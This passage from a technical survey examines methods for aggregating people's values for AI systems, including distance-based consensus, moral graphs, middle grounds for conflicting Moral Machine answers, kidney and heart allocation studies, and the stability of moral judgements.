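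| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Averaging positions, as p = 2 does, is equivalent to the points system that the three friends used for their holiday, so it violates Arrow's independence condition. The egalitarian consensus is a five-way tie, which happens whenever some people rank each value first and others rank it last. This is probably true of most large groups, in which case their egalitarian rankings contain no information. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest disagreement about any value's position from 3 places to 2, but raised the average disagreement by up to 8%.

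The tables linking values to options had a similar problem. With p = 1, the consensus was that no value is relevant to any option, because no link had majority support. With p = ∞, every entry was one half. Only the mean was informative, showing, for instance, that 45% of participants connected leadership with the option in which the municipality takes the lead.

This fits poorly with the rankings. The municipality's plan received the most points and had the strongest link to any value, yet leadership is tied for last. Cost-effectiveness ranks first, although no more than 13% of participants connected it with any one option. Its first place may come partly from the coding, because the method's starting table links cost-effectiveness to all six options, so everyone's score for it starts at the full 100 points.

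### Religion in 34 countries

For their other case, Lera-Leri and colleagues compared religiosity with permissiveness across 34 countries from the European Values Study. They measured a country's degree of preference for religiosity as the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives. A consensus above 0.5 means that religiosity is preferred to permissiveness.

| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
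| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

If countries are weighted by population, the result flips between p = 2 and p = 3. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain lean towards permissiveness, but they matter less as p increases. At p = ∞, the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). Any other country could change its answer to any value between those two without affecting the result.

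Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to find the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. That value was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. So except at the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes, how egalitarian a given p is depends on the survey answers.

### Letting stakeholders choose the principle

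In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri object to letting the system's designer choose p and instead derive it from the stakeholders' own ethical principles. They use the 2016 European Social Survey and treat each country as one stakeholder. They classify people who agreed that a fair society should have only small differences in living standards as egalitarians, and those who disagreed as utilitarians.

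These leanings also have to be combined, which requires a separate p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri tried p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result barely changed, averaged all the results, and selected the p whose result was closest to that average. They got p = 2.5 and used it to combine the countries' views on tradition, enjoyment and a proposed European benefit scheme.

As described, the procedure would give the same p for two groups with exactly opposite leanings, because swapping the labels "egalitarian" and "utilitarian" throughout the data doesn't change any of the distances. The value of p depends on how the answers are spread out, not on which principle people favour.

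To evaluate their method, Trevorrow and Ajmeri let each country "vote" for the one of five consensuses closest to its own values. Their method won with 10 of the 23 votes. The consensus for p = 2.2, which is halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results in Lera-Leri and colleagues' sense, came second with 7. But the two consensuses differ by only about 0.01 in the published figures, and the halfway rule had the lower median disagreement. It also won in seven of eight tests with made-up principles, although it uses no information about anyone's principles. Trevorrow and Ajmeri point out that these measures are based only on people's values. Someone might reasonably prefer a result further from her own values if she thinks the group reached it fairly.

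The method moves the aggregation problem up a level, because the group now needs a rule for combining people's views about rules. Suppose three people rate how far they favour the egalitarian rule over the utilitarian one, and answer 0.2, 0.3 and 1. Combining these answers by the utilitarian rule gives 0.3, so the utilitarian rule wins, while combining them by the egalitarian rule gives 0.6, so the egalitarian rule wins. Asking people which rule should combine their answers would only repeat the problem. Trevorrow and Ajmeri's average over many values of p stops the regress, but they concede that some bias remains because the result depends on where the series of values ends.

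Moving up a level could still help if people agree more about principles than about values. In the five countries for which Trevorrow and Ajmeri give figures, egalitarian answers outnumber utilitarian ones, from 1,394 against 188 in Austria to 893 against 683 in the Czech Republic. Where everyone leans the same way, any sensible rule would give the same answer, and the regress matters little. But the survey question is weak evidence of agreement about principles, because a person can want small differences in income and also want the majority to decide which values come first.

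### Several value systems instead of one

A compromise may represent nobody. For example, if three people hold values of 0, 0.1 and 1, their average is about 0.37. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a society by several value systems, each shared by a group of people. Its method learns these value systems from choices between pairs of options, so participants don't have to supply numbers.

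The method assumes that everyone agrees on how well each option serves each value. Each group has its own weights for the values, which add up to 1, and an option's score for a group is the weighted sum of how well it serves each value. In the model, an option with score A is preferred to one with score B with probability eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ), which is one half when the scores are equal.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by three measures. Coherence is how often the shared meanings match people's own comparisons of how well two options serve a value. Representativeness is how often a group's weights correctly predict its members' choices. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree about a pair of options. Giving each person a separate value system would represent everyone best but produce many nearly identical systems, while using a single system would be simplest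 but represent people worst.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the method to real choices between train journeys. The method suits this case because a travel planner can give different advice to different groups. A municipality that needs one energy policy would still have to combine the groups' value systems. The assumption of shared meanings also excludes disagreements like the one about funeral dress, which Lera-Leri and colleagues wanted to represent.

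### Asking which value is wiser

Choices between options may reveal something other than values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that representing values as numerical utilities ignores the possibility that some are incommensurable.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people about their values directly. They adapt the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be both open and intimate, but only intimacy is a value in this sense.

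A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a question, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. It then helps the participant write a "values card", because single words such as "freedom" or "tradition" are too vague. One card might say that the answer should help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another that it should help her find people with more life experience.

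Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. The results form a "moral graph", a set of entries that each consist of a context, a value and a wiser value. An entry looks much like the lockdown rule:

context → Value₁ ≺ Value₂

However, ≺ now means "is less wise than" and compares ways of answering a question instead of outcomes. Nobody has to derive the preference from a ranking of worlds, so none of the liftings is needed. The definition of the graph doesn't make "wiser" transitive. If participants voted on each pair of values separately, their majorities could form a cycle like the friends' holiday votes.

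Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top. The researchers had not designated any experts, whereas Lera-Leri and colleagues have to set each person's influence in advance.

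These figures suggest that people would accept the process. They don't show that the winning values are wiser, and three questions put to people in one country are a narrow test. The chatbot's wording may also have made opposing values sound more alike than they are. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a good target for training AI should be fine-grained, generalizable, scalable, robust against manipulation, legitimate and auditable. They consider the moral graph promising on all six criteria, but they left training a model on it to future work.

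Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later joined a larger group to propose "thick models of value" in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). The paper argues that a ranking records what someone prefers but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste. But the first group may think that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second that harmful speech threatens people's dignity, and they could discuss these reasons. Thick models are meant to represent such reasons and to distinguish values from addictions, passing fashions and social pressure. The paper proposes that institutions as well as AI systems use these models, but concedes that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

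### What a proof could check

Montes and Sierra (2020), who build on the model of graded preferences, assume that we should be able to prove that a designed system complies with our values. For the distance method, a proof assistant could confirm, for example, that p = 2 always gives the mean, or that for every finite p above 1, a value that everyone ranks above another also ranks above it in the consensus.

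For p = 1, this last property can fail. Suppose one person ranks A first and B second, and another ranks A fourth and B fifth. Any position from 1 to 4 minimises the summed distance for A, and any position from 2 to 5 does so for B. The consensus can therefore put A fourth and B second, although both people rank A higher. Anyone attempting a formal proof would find this gap, and the designer could close it with a rule for choosing among equally good solutions.

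The gap may affect the European result. With 34 countries of equal influence, every number between the 17th and 18th answers, in ranked order, is an equally good consensus at p = 1. If the lower of those two answers is below 0.5, the narrow win for religiosity, at 0.504, depends on which solution the software returned.

A proof could also establish how much the result depends on the scale. Squaring the answers 0, 0.1 and 1 gives 0, 0.01 and 1, which keeps their order. The median is still the second person's answer. The midpoint is 0.5 on both scales, but 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to about 0.71 on the old one. So the median of a single weight requires only that answers can be put in order, while the mean and the midpoint also require the distances between answers to be meaningful.

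Whether these numbers are meaningful depends on what respondents meant, as with the weights elicited for transplant policy. Georgia's 0.94 means that 94% of respondents there called religion important. They were not asked to compare religiosity with permissiveness, and a country where everyone cared slightly about religion would have scored 1.

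## Middle grounds between opposed answers to the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in 2016, asked people for direct comparisons. It showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked which of two groups of pedestrians or passengers the car should spare. The groups differed in features such as gender, age, fitness and species, according to Inside Science. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

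One way to use these answers is to pool them, as Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did with data from 1.3 million people in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), they represented each option as a list of numbers and each participant as a list of weights, which together give every option a score. They then combined everyone's weights into one list, so that a car could choose the option with the highest score. This nearly always produces a verdict, but it may reflect little of what people in the minority think.

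In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) look instead for a "middle ground", a set of statements that people with opposed answers could all accept. They suggest this as a first step towards resolving a disagreement, for example in a hiring committee or over who should receive a kidney.

### Orders of importance

Let (1, 4, 0) stand for saving one adult, four children and no dogs. In an example based on George and Ozaki's, Maya would save this group rather than (2, 3, 3), and Leo would do the opposite:

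- Maya: (2, 3, 3) ≺ (1, 4, 0)
- Leo: (1, 4, 0) ≺ (2, 3, 3)

The respondents' answers don't include their reasons. The theory assumes that each respondent orders the features by importance, and that more of any feature is never worse. Each possible order is a "model".

A lexicographic model is a list of one or more features. We compare two outcomes on the first feature and move to the next only if they are tied. Under (children, adults, dogs), the group with more children is preferred, regardless of the number of adults and dogs. A model can leave out features, which then don't count.

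A hierarchical model is a list of sets of features. Each set is one level, at which we combine the values of its features, for instance by adding them. The model ({adults, children}, {children}) first compares the number of humans, then breaks ties by the number of children, and ignores dogs. It agrees with Maya, since both groups contain five humans but hers has more children. A lexicographic model is a hierarchical model with one feature in each set.

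These models can directly represent one feature outweighing another, which a CP-net cannot. But that priority is unconditional, so the models can't represent a rule that gives children priority only if they were crossing legally.

They also restrict how numbers can matter. Lexicographic models don't account for the size of a difference, so none fits someone who would save one adult over one child, but five children over one adult. A hierarchical model that counts humans first and then adults fits these choices. If the same person would also save one adult over two children, no hierarchical model based on addition fits. The weights that Noothigattu and colleagues use can fit all three choices, for example by counting an adult three times as much as a child.

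### The five postulates

Let Φ₁, …, Φₙ be the stakeholders' sets of statements, and let mod(Φ) be the set of models that satisfy every statement in Φ. Φ ⊨ φ means that φ holds in all of these models. Each stakeholder's own set must be non-trivial, meaning that some models satisfy it and others don't. A middle ground is a set Φ that meets five postulates:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
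| P1 | The set is non-trivial. | mod(Φ) is neither empty nor the set of all models |
| P2 | If everyone's statements are consistent together, the middle ground is equivalent to all of them combined. | if mod(Φ₁ ∪ … ∪ Φₙ) ≠ ∅, then mod(Φ) = mod(Φ₁ ∪ … ∪ Φₙ) |
| P3 | Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement that a stakeholder made. | for all φ ∈ Φ, all i and all φᵢ ∈ Φᵢ, mod({φ, φᵢ}) ≠ ∅ |
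| P4 | Each statement in it follows from what at least one stakeholder said. | for all φ ∈ Φ, there is an i with Φᵢ ⊨ φ |
| P5 | No logically stronger set meets P1 to P4. | there is no Φ′ meeting P1 to P4 with Φ′ ⊨ Φ but not Φ ⊨ Φ′ |

The definition works for any logic with statements and models, not only for preferences.

For Maya and Leo, George and Ozaki propose taking the dogs out of Leo's group and weakening "better" to "at least as good":

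(2, 3, 0) ⪯ (1, 4, 0)

With lexicographic models, this follows from Maya's answer. Her group has more children than Leo's but fewer adults and fewer dogs, so she can prefer it only if children come first in her list. She must then also prefer (1, 4, 0) to (2, 3, 0), so P4 is met.

The statement is also compatible with Leo's answer, because he may rank dogs first and children second. In that case, he prefers (2, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 0) because it has more dogs. Without the dogs, he prefers (1, 4, 0) because it has more children, so P3 is met.

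The same reasoning supports the strict statement (2, 3, 0) ≺ (1, 4, 0), so the weakening to "at least as good" is unnecessary.

### Finding a middle ground

P3 and P4 apply to statements one at a time, which makes the algorithm simple:

1. If everyone's statements are consistent together, return all of them.
2. Otherwise, list every non-trivial statement in the language.
3. Keep those that are compatible with each single statement by each stakeholder.
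4. Of these, keep those that follow from at least one stakeholder's statements.
5. Return every consistent set of the remaining statements to which no other remaining statement can be added.

George and Ozaki describe the sets in step 5 as "cardinality-maximal". If this meant the sets with the most statements, the algorithm could miss a middle ground that is smaller than another, because P5 only requires that nothing can be added to the set.

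Suppose the only features are adults and children, and two people disagree about whether to save one adult or one child. Their middle ground contains two statements, apart from equivalent ones: saving an adult is better than saving nobody, and so is saving a child. These are not trivial, because a model may leave out either feature. The two people can therefore agree that adults and children both matter, but this does not settle whom the car should save. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision.

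Maya and Leo's case has the opposite problem. In a lexicographic model, all that matters is which group has more of each feature, or whether they tie. With three features this gives 27 patterns, each with a strict and a non-strict version, so there are 54 kinds of statement. Working through them, twelve survive steps 2 to 4. Eleven follow from Maya's answer. The only one that follows from Leo's is that, with equal numbers of children, a group with more adults and more dogs is better. All twelve hold if children come first and adults second, so together they are the only middle ground. They include:

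- (2, 3, 0) ≺ (1, 4, 0), which requires children to come before adults
- (2, 3, 3) ≺ (2, 4, 0), which requires children to come before dogs

If both are true, children come first, so (2, 3, 3) ≺ (1, 4, 0). This is Maya's original answer, so the "middle ground" decides the dilemma entirely in her favour.

Leo loses because his answer has two possible explanations. He may put dogs first, which is compatible with children coming before adults, or he may put adults first, which is compatible with children coming before dogs. P3 tests each statement separately, so both pass, although no single order of importance fits both statements and Leo's answer. Much more follows from Maya's answer because it has only one explanation. It seems unfair for people to have less influence because their choice has more possible explanations.

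George and Ozaki warn that a middle ground may oppose a collection of preferences, much as majority votes on separate propositions can be jointly inconsistent. In this example, the middle ground contradicts Leo's only statement. Hierarchical models make the problem less severe here. If we add the numbers at each level, the two statements above no longer imply Maya's answer, because someone who counts humans first, and then children and dogs together, can accept both statements and still side with Leo.

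Another remedy would be to strengthen P3 by requiring the whole middle ground to be compatible with each stakeholder's view. The two statements could then no longer appear in the same set, and each would belong to a different middle ground. George and Ozaki leave open whether a stronger P3 would make middle grounds unique, but this version would not.

### No middle ground, or several

There may be no middle ground. Suppose two members of a hiring committee score candidates 1 or 0 on research and on teaching. One thinks that a candidate who is good only at research is at least as good as one who is good at both. The other thinks the same about a candidate who is good only at teaching.

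- (1, 1) ⪯ (1, 0)
- (1, 1) ⪯ (0, 1)

Any model that counts teaching ranks (1, 1) above (1, 0), so only "research and nothing else" fits the first statement. Similarly, only "teaching and nothing else" fits the second. By P3 and P4, every statement in a middle ground would have to hold under both models. But if one candidate is at least as good as another on research alone and on teaching alone, then she is at least as good under every model, so the statement is trivial. The same goes for "strictly better". George and Ozaki prove the result using two abstract features with the same structure. The result requires an extreme disagreement, in which each member gives no weight to what the other cares about.

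There can also be several middle grounds. Suppose Nora would save an adult rather than a child, and a dog rather than a cat, while Omar would do the opposite in both cases. Now suppose the choice is to save either an adult and a dog or a child and a cat.

Nora must prefer the adult and the dog. Children can't be first on her list because adults come before them, and cats can't be first because dogs come before them. By the same argument, Omar must prefer the child and the cat.

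Each of these conclusions is compatible with each of the other person's statements taken individually. For example, someone who puts dogs first and children second agrees with both Nora's conclusion and Omar's preference for a child over an adult. Both conclusions therefore pass P3 and P4, but they contradict each other, so one middle ground includes Nora's and another includes Omar's. George and Ozaki, who give this counterexample with abstract features, also prove that any two middle grounds are either equivalent or inconsistent. If there are several, someone has to choose, and the postulates give no reason to prefer one.

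### How hard the computation is

For lexicographic models, earlier work by Nic Wilson and colleagues shows that a program can check in polynomial time whether statements are consistent and what follows from them. George and Ozaki prove that it can also decide quickly whether a middle ground exists. It needs to test only two statements for each feature:

- having every feature except this one is at least as good as having only this one
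- having every feature except this one is better than having none

A middle ground exists if everyone's statements are consistent, or if at least one of these statements meets P3 and P4. For adults, children and dogs, there are six such statements.

Constructing a middle ground takes much longer, because the algorithm considers every kind of statement. There are 54 kinds with three features, but about seven billion with twenty. George and Ozaki don't know whether a fast method exists.

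For hierarchical models, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 11. The proof introduces a feature for each number and one for the target, then compares an outcome that scores 3, 5 and 8 on the number features with one that scores 11 on the target feature. Three preference statements require these outcomes to be equally good and the target feature to count. A model can satisfy them only if one of its levels combines the target feature with number features that add up to 11, in this case 3 and 8. Finding a model therefore solves the subset-sum problem.

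Checking whether a statement follows from others is coNP-complete, meaning that checking whether it does *not* follow is NP-complete. P1 and P4 are subject to the same difficulties.

### Rules with exceptions

An earlier version of the idea applies to conditional rules. In Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, stakeholders supply rules in Horn logic, where one or more conditions joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion. Their example is a police robot that finds a child smoking where smoking is forbidden:

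- illegal activity → call the police
- illegal activity ∧ child → alert the parents

The stakeholders agree that the robot should not do both. The algorithm treats the more specific rule as an exception and narrows the general one to "illegal activity ∧ adult → call the police". This follows the legal principle that specific laws override general ones.

The definition has six postulates. The result must be coherent, so that it never recommends two incompatible actions. If the stakeholders' rules are already coherent together, the result must be equivalent to all of them combined. It must not directly oppose any stakeholder's rule. Every rule in it must follow from a single rule that a stakeholder supplied, and it must keep every stakeholder's rule, at least in a weaker form. The sixth postulate keeps out irrelevant conditions. Without it, the robot could restore coherence by calling the police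 only when its battery is low.

Ozaki and colleagues show that a common ground exists and can be found in polynomial time if the combined rules include no redundant rule, do not form a loop, and are not "in conflict". A conflict is an incoherence that no suitable exception can remove, as when one stakeholder would always call the police about illegal activity and another would always alert the parents. Opposite answers to the same Moral Machine dilemma conflict in this way when written as rules, because they have the same conditions and incompatible conclusions, so their result does not guarantee a common ground in this case.

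George and Ozaki's more general definition doesn't replace this one. Horn rules of this kind never contradict each other logically, because a model in which every proposition is true satisfies them all. Under P2, the robot's two rules would therefore remain unchanged. The more general definition also has no postulate that preserves part of each stakeholder's view. George and Ozaki report that a 2024 journal version of the Horn method covers the Moral Machine.

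Belief merging is another way to combine conflicting statements. George and Ozaki cite work by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, in which an operator returns the set of beliefs closest to everyone's that satisfies given constraints. Suppose the robot must call either the police or the parents, but not both, and one stakeholder wants the police while two want the parents. If distance is the number of calls on which an option differs from a stakeholder's view, "police only" has a total distance of 4 and "parents only" has 2, so the robot calls the parents. Unlike a middle ground, a merged result must always exist, and with summed distances it depends on how many people hold each view.

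### What millions of participants would do to it

A middle ground does not depend on how many participants give each answer, so a million participants who give the same answer count as much as one. This protects minorities, but it gives every participant a veto through P3. For example, PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018) reports that respondents preferred saving a person to saving an animal. A single participant who would save one dog rather than one person is enough to keep the opposite statement off the list that the algorithm builds.

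P4 is permissive in a different way, because one stakeholder's view is enough to justify a statement. Suppose one participant thinks that saving an adult is at least as good as saving an adult and a child, so saving the child as well adds nothing. Another would save a child rather than an adult. With lexicographic models, the only middle ground is that saving an adult is better than saving nobody. "Saving a child is better than saving nobody" follows from the second participant's answer but contradicts the first participant's view. The whole middle ground therefore comes from the participant with the more extreme opinion.

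Requiring every statement to follow from *each* stakeholder's view would prevent this, but the stakeholders here would then have no statements in common, and neither would the two people who disagree about saving an adult or a child. A better compromise might be to accept a statement if a certain share of participants supports it and no sufficiently large group vetoes it, but this would again raise the question of where to set the thresholds.

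George and Ozaki take examples from the Moral Machine but do not run their method on participants' answers. A test on those answers would first need to find how many participants fit any lexicographic or hierarchical model, because the definition excludes anyone whose answers are inconsistent. It could then draw small groups at random and record how often they have a middle ground, how often that middle ground decides a dilemma, and whose answers it matches. The Moral Machine's data are public, and using small groups and few features would keep the computation manageable.

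## Organ allocation and the stability of people's moral judgements

The Moral Machine's crashes are hypothetical, but doctors do have to choose between patients when organs are scarce. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) turned people's answers about such choices into scores for an allocation algorithm and tested the algorithm in simulation.

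In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that give the most patients a kidney, and several solutions often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use moral judgements to break such ties.

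### From survey answers to kidney matches

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four features of patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People listed age 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

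The team kept the top three features and gave each two settings. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged every pair, giving 8,092 choices.

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. If two patients have scores p and q, a randomly selected participant picks the first with probability p/(p + q). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same model for train journeys, with eᴬ as the score.

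| Patient | Chosen in | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

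The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour a preferred patient, because the survey did not include comparisons between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of this difference occurred among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

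The matches were almost the same when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. An ordering of the eight kinds, which a preference logic can supply, would therefore have been enough here.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would want more than two age settings, expert advice about matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer, and input from patients, donors and doctors. Because they fitted the scores to all the answers, the study doesn't test how well the scores predict new answers. Axioms fitted to known rulings have the same limitation.

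### Lesser reasons that add up

The scores are relevant to Bench-Capon and Sartor's question of whether several lesser values can together defeat a greater one. Age outweighs drinking, since the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily ranks above the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and age also outweighs cancer. But drinking and cancer together outweigh age, because the 30-year-old with both ranks below the healthy 70-year-old. The union property of the operator ⊕ rules out this pattern, since it implies that a value outweighing each of two others also outweighs them together.

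However, the pattern doesn't show that any participant adds reasons up. Suppose three people each use a strict order of importance:

- Ana: age, then drinking, then cancer
- Ben: drinking, then age, then cancer
- Cleo: cancer, then age, then drinking

By two votes to one, the three people prefer both the young drinker and the young cancer patient to the healthy 70-year-old, but they prefer the healthy 70-year-old to the young drinker with cancer by the same margin. Yet none of the three lets two less important features together outweigh a more important one. An apparent combination of values in pooled answers may therefore come entirely from stakeholder aggregation. Researchers would have to look at each participant's 28 answers to find out whether it does.

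### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) think that asking people about individual patients confuses means with ends. They instead ask which results people want the whole transplant system to produce, then use an algorithm to find a policy that produces them.

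Each question compares two outcomes on six measures: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the transplant rate, the transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find. In one example, option B offers more years of life and fewer deaths on the waiting list than A, but fewer transplants for patients from poor communities. Participants choose A, B or "too close to call".

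The method assumes that a participant's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where each x is a measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and no weight is negative. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, finding the best outcome for even two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of measures.

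The questions come in two phases:

1. The program starts with every possible set of weights. If a participant prefers x to y, it discards all the weights that would give y the higher score. It then asks about two outcomes that score equally under the weights at the centre of what remains, so either answer removes a large part.
2. After at most 30 questions, it turns to a list of millions of candidate outcomes. The participant sorts a small random sample by answering more pairwise questions, and the program removes every candidate that her answers show to be no better than the current favourite. It repeats this until few candidates are left.

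Her favourite outcome reveals her weights because the program scales each candidate so that the squares of its six numbers add up to 1. Among such candidates, the one with the highest weighted sum has numbers in the same proportions as the weights.

If the participant has fixed weights and never makes a mistake, the estimate is within a distance of 0.05 of her true weights. The expected number of questions also has an upper limit, which grows roughly with the square of the number of measures. Neither guarantee applies to someone whose answers don't fit any weights. In simulations with large random errors in the answers, the distance stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target.

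### Averaging the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues combine the participants' weights by averaging them, as the distance-based consensus does at p = 2. Maximising the resulting utility is the same as maximising the participants' average utility. The guarantee still holds, because if every individual estimate is within 0.05 of its true value, the average estimate is within 0.05 of the true average.

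Before averaging, the team scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This gives more total weight to people who care about several measures. Someone who cares about only one measure contributes a total weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six contributes about 0.41 for each, or 2.45 in total. Both would contribute the same total if the weights themselves had to add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires a common scale and that this alternative is possible, but the participants' answers do not determine which scale is fair.

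### What the heart study tested on people

The study had 26 participants from academic communities, who each answered about 40 questions on average. People who gave up early are not included. Years of life gained received an average weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. The two measures for disadvantaged patients received about 0.1 each.

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the program had not used to estimate her weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those that were "too close to call". The second figure rises to 93.6% if predictions that favour the wrong outcome by no more than 0.1 also count as correct, but this excuses mistakes on the questions where people find it hardest to choose.

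The team also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of the test answers and the best language model predicted 79.2%. The difference is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that weighted sums describe people's values better.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility. In a simulation based on data from April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement doesn't require knowing the participants' weights in detail. The 95% figure measures only how well the policy serves the estimated utility, not whether the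 participants would choose it.

### Asking the same question again

Both studies treat a person's answer as a sign of a lasting preference. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by asking people the same questions about kidney allocation in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

The researchers ran one study with 30 people and another with 82. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers expected near-unanimous answers to three of these six pairs and disagreement about the other three. They changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice.

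A participant's stability on a pair is the share of times she picked the patient she picked more often. If she picks A eight times and B twice, her stability is 80%. The second study described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight, and had these results:

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
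| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time. This rate varied a lot between individuals, with standard deviations of about 14 or 15 percentage points. Accidental responses do not seem to explain the reversals, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them. Reversals were more common on pairs that took longer to answer and, most clearly, on those that people found difficult.

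Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each session separately and found that a participant's models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. They cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

These results are a particular problem for methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. Zilberstein and colleagues' program looks for outcomes that score equally under its current estimate. If the estimate is good, participants find questions about these outcomes difficult and are most likely to reverse their answers to them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends checking the modelling assumptions and how much people's answers are likely to vary before using such a method.

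### The highest score a model can reach

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same question. If a participant is asked one question ten times and picks patient A eight times, the model can match at most eight of her answers, even if it describes her values perfectly. Her stability, in this case 80%, is therefore the highest rate at which the model can match her answers.

In the second study, average stability on the three controversial pairs was 86.7%, so even a separate model for each participant could not be more accurate than that on those pairs. On a test with equal numbers of controversial and uncontroversial pairs, the limit would be about 93%.

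A single model for everyone has a much lower accuracy limit, because it must give all participants the same verdict. At best, it picks the more popular patient in each pair, which matches 62.7% of the answers to the controversial pairs. People's own inconsistency thus lowers the limit by about 13 percentage points, and disagreement between people lowers it by another 24.

The measured stability slightly overstates how accurately a model could predict new answers, because it always counts the patient the person chose more often. Someone who tossed a coin in each of ten sessions would have an average stability of 62%, but no model could predict more than half of her next answers.

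If someone gives her usual answer to a question with probability s each time, independently of her other answers, two of her answers agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². For s = 0.867, her previous answer would therefore match her next one 77% of the time. A model that always gives her usual answer would match it 87% of the time.

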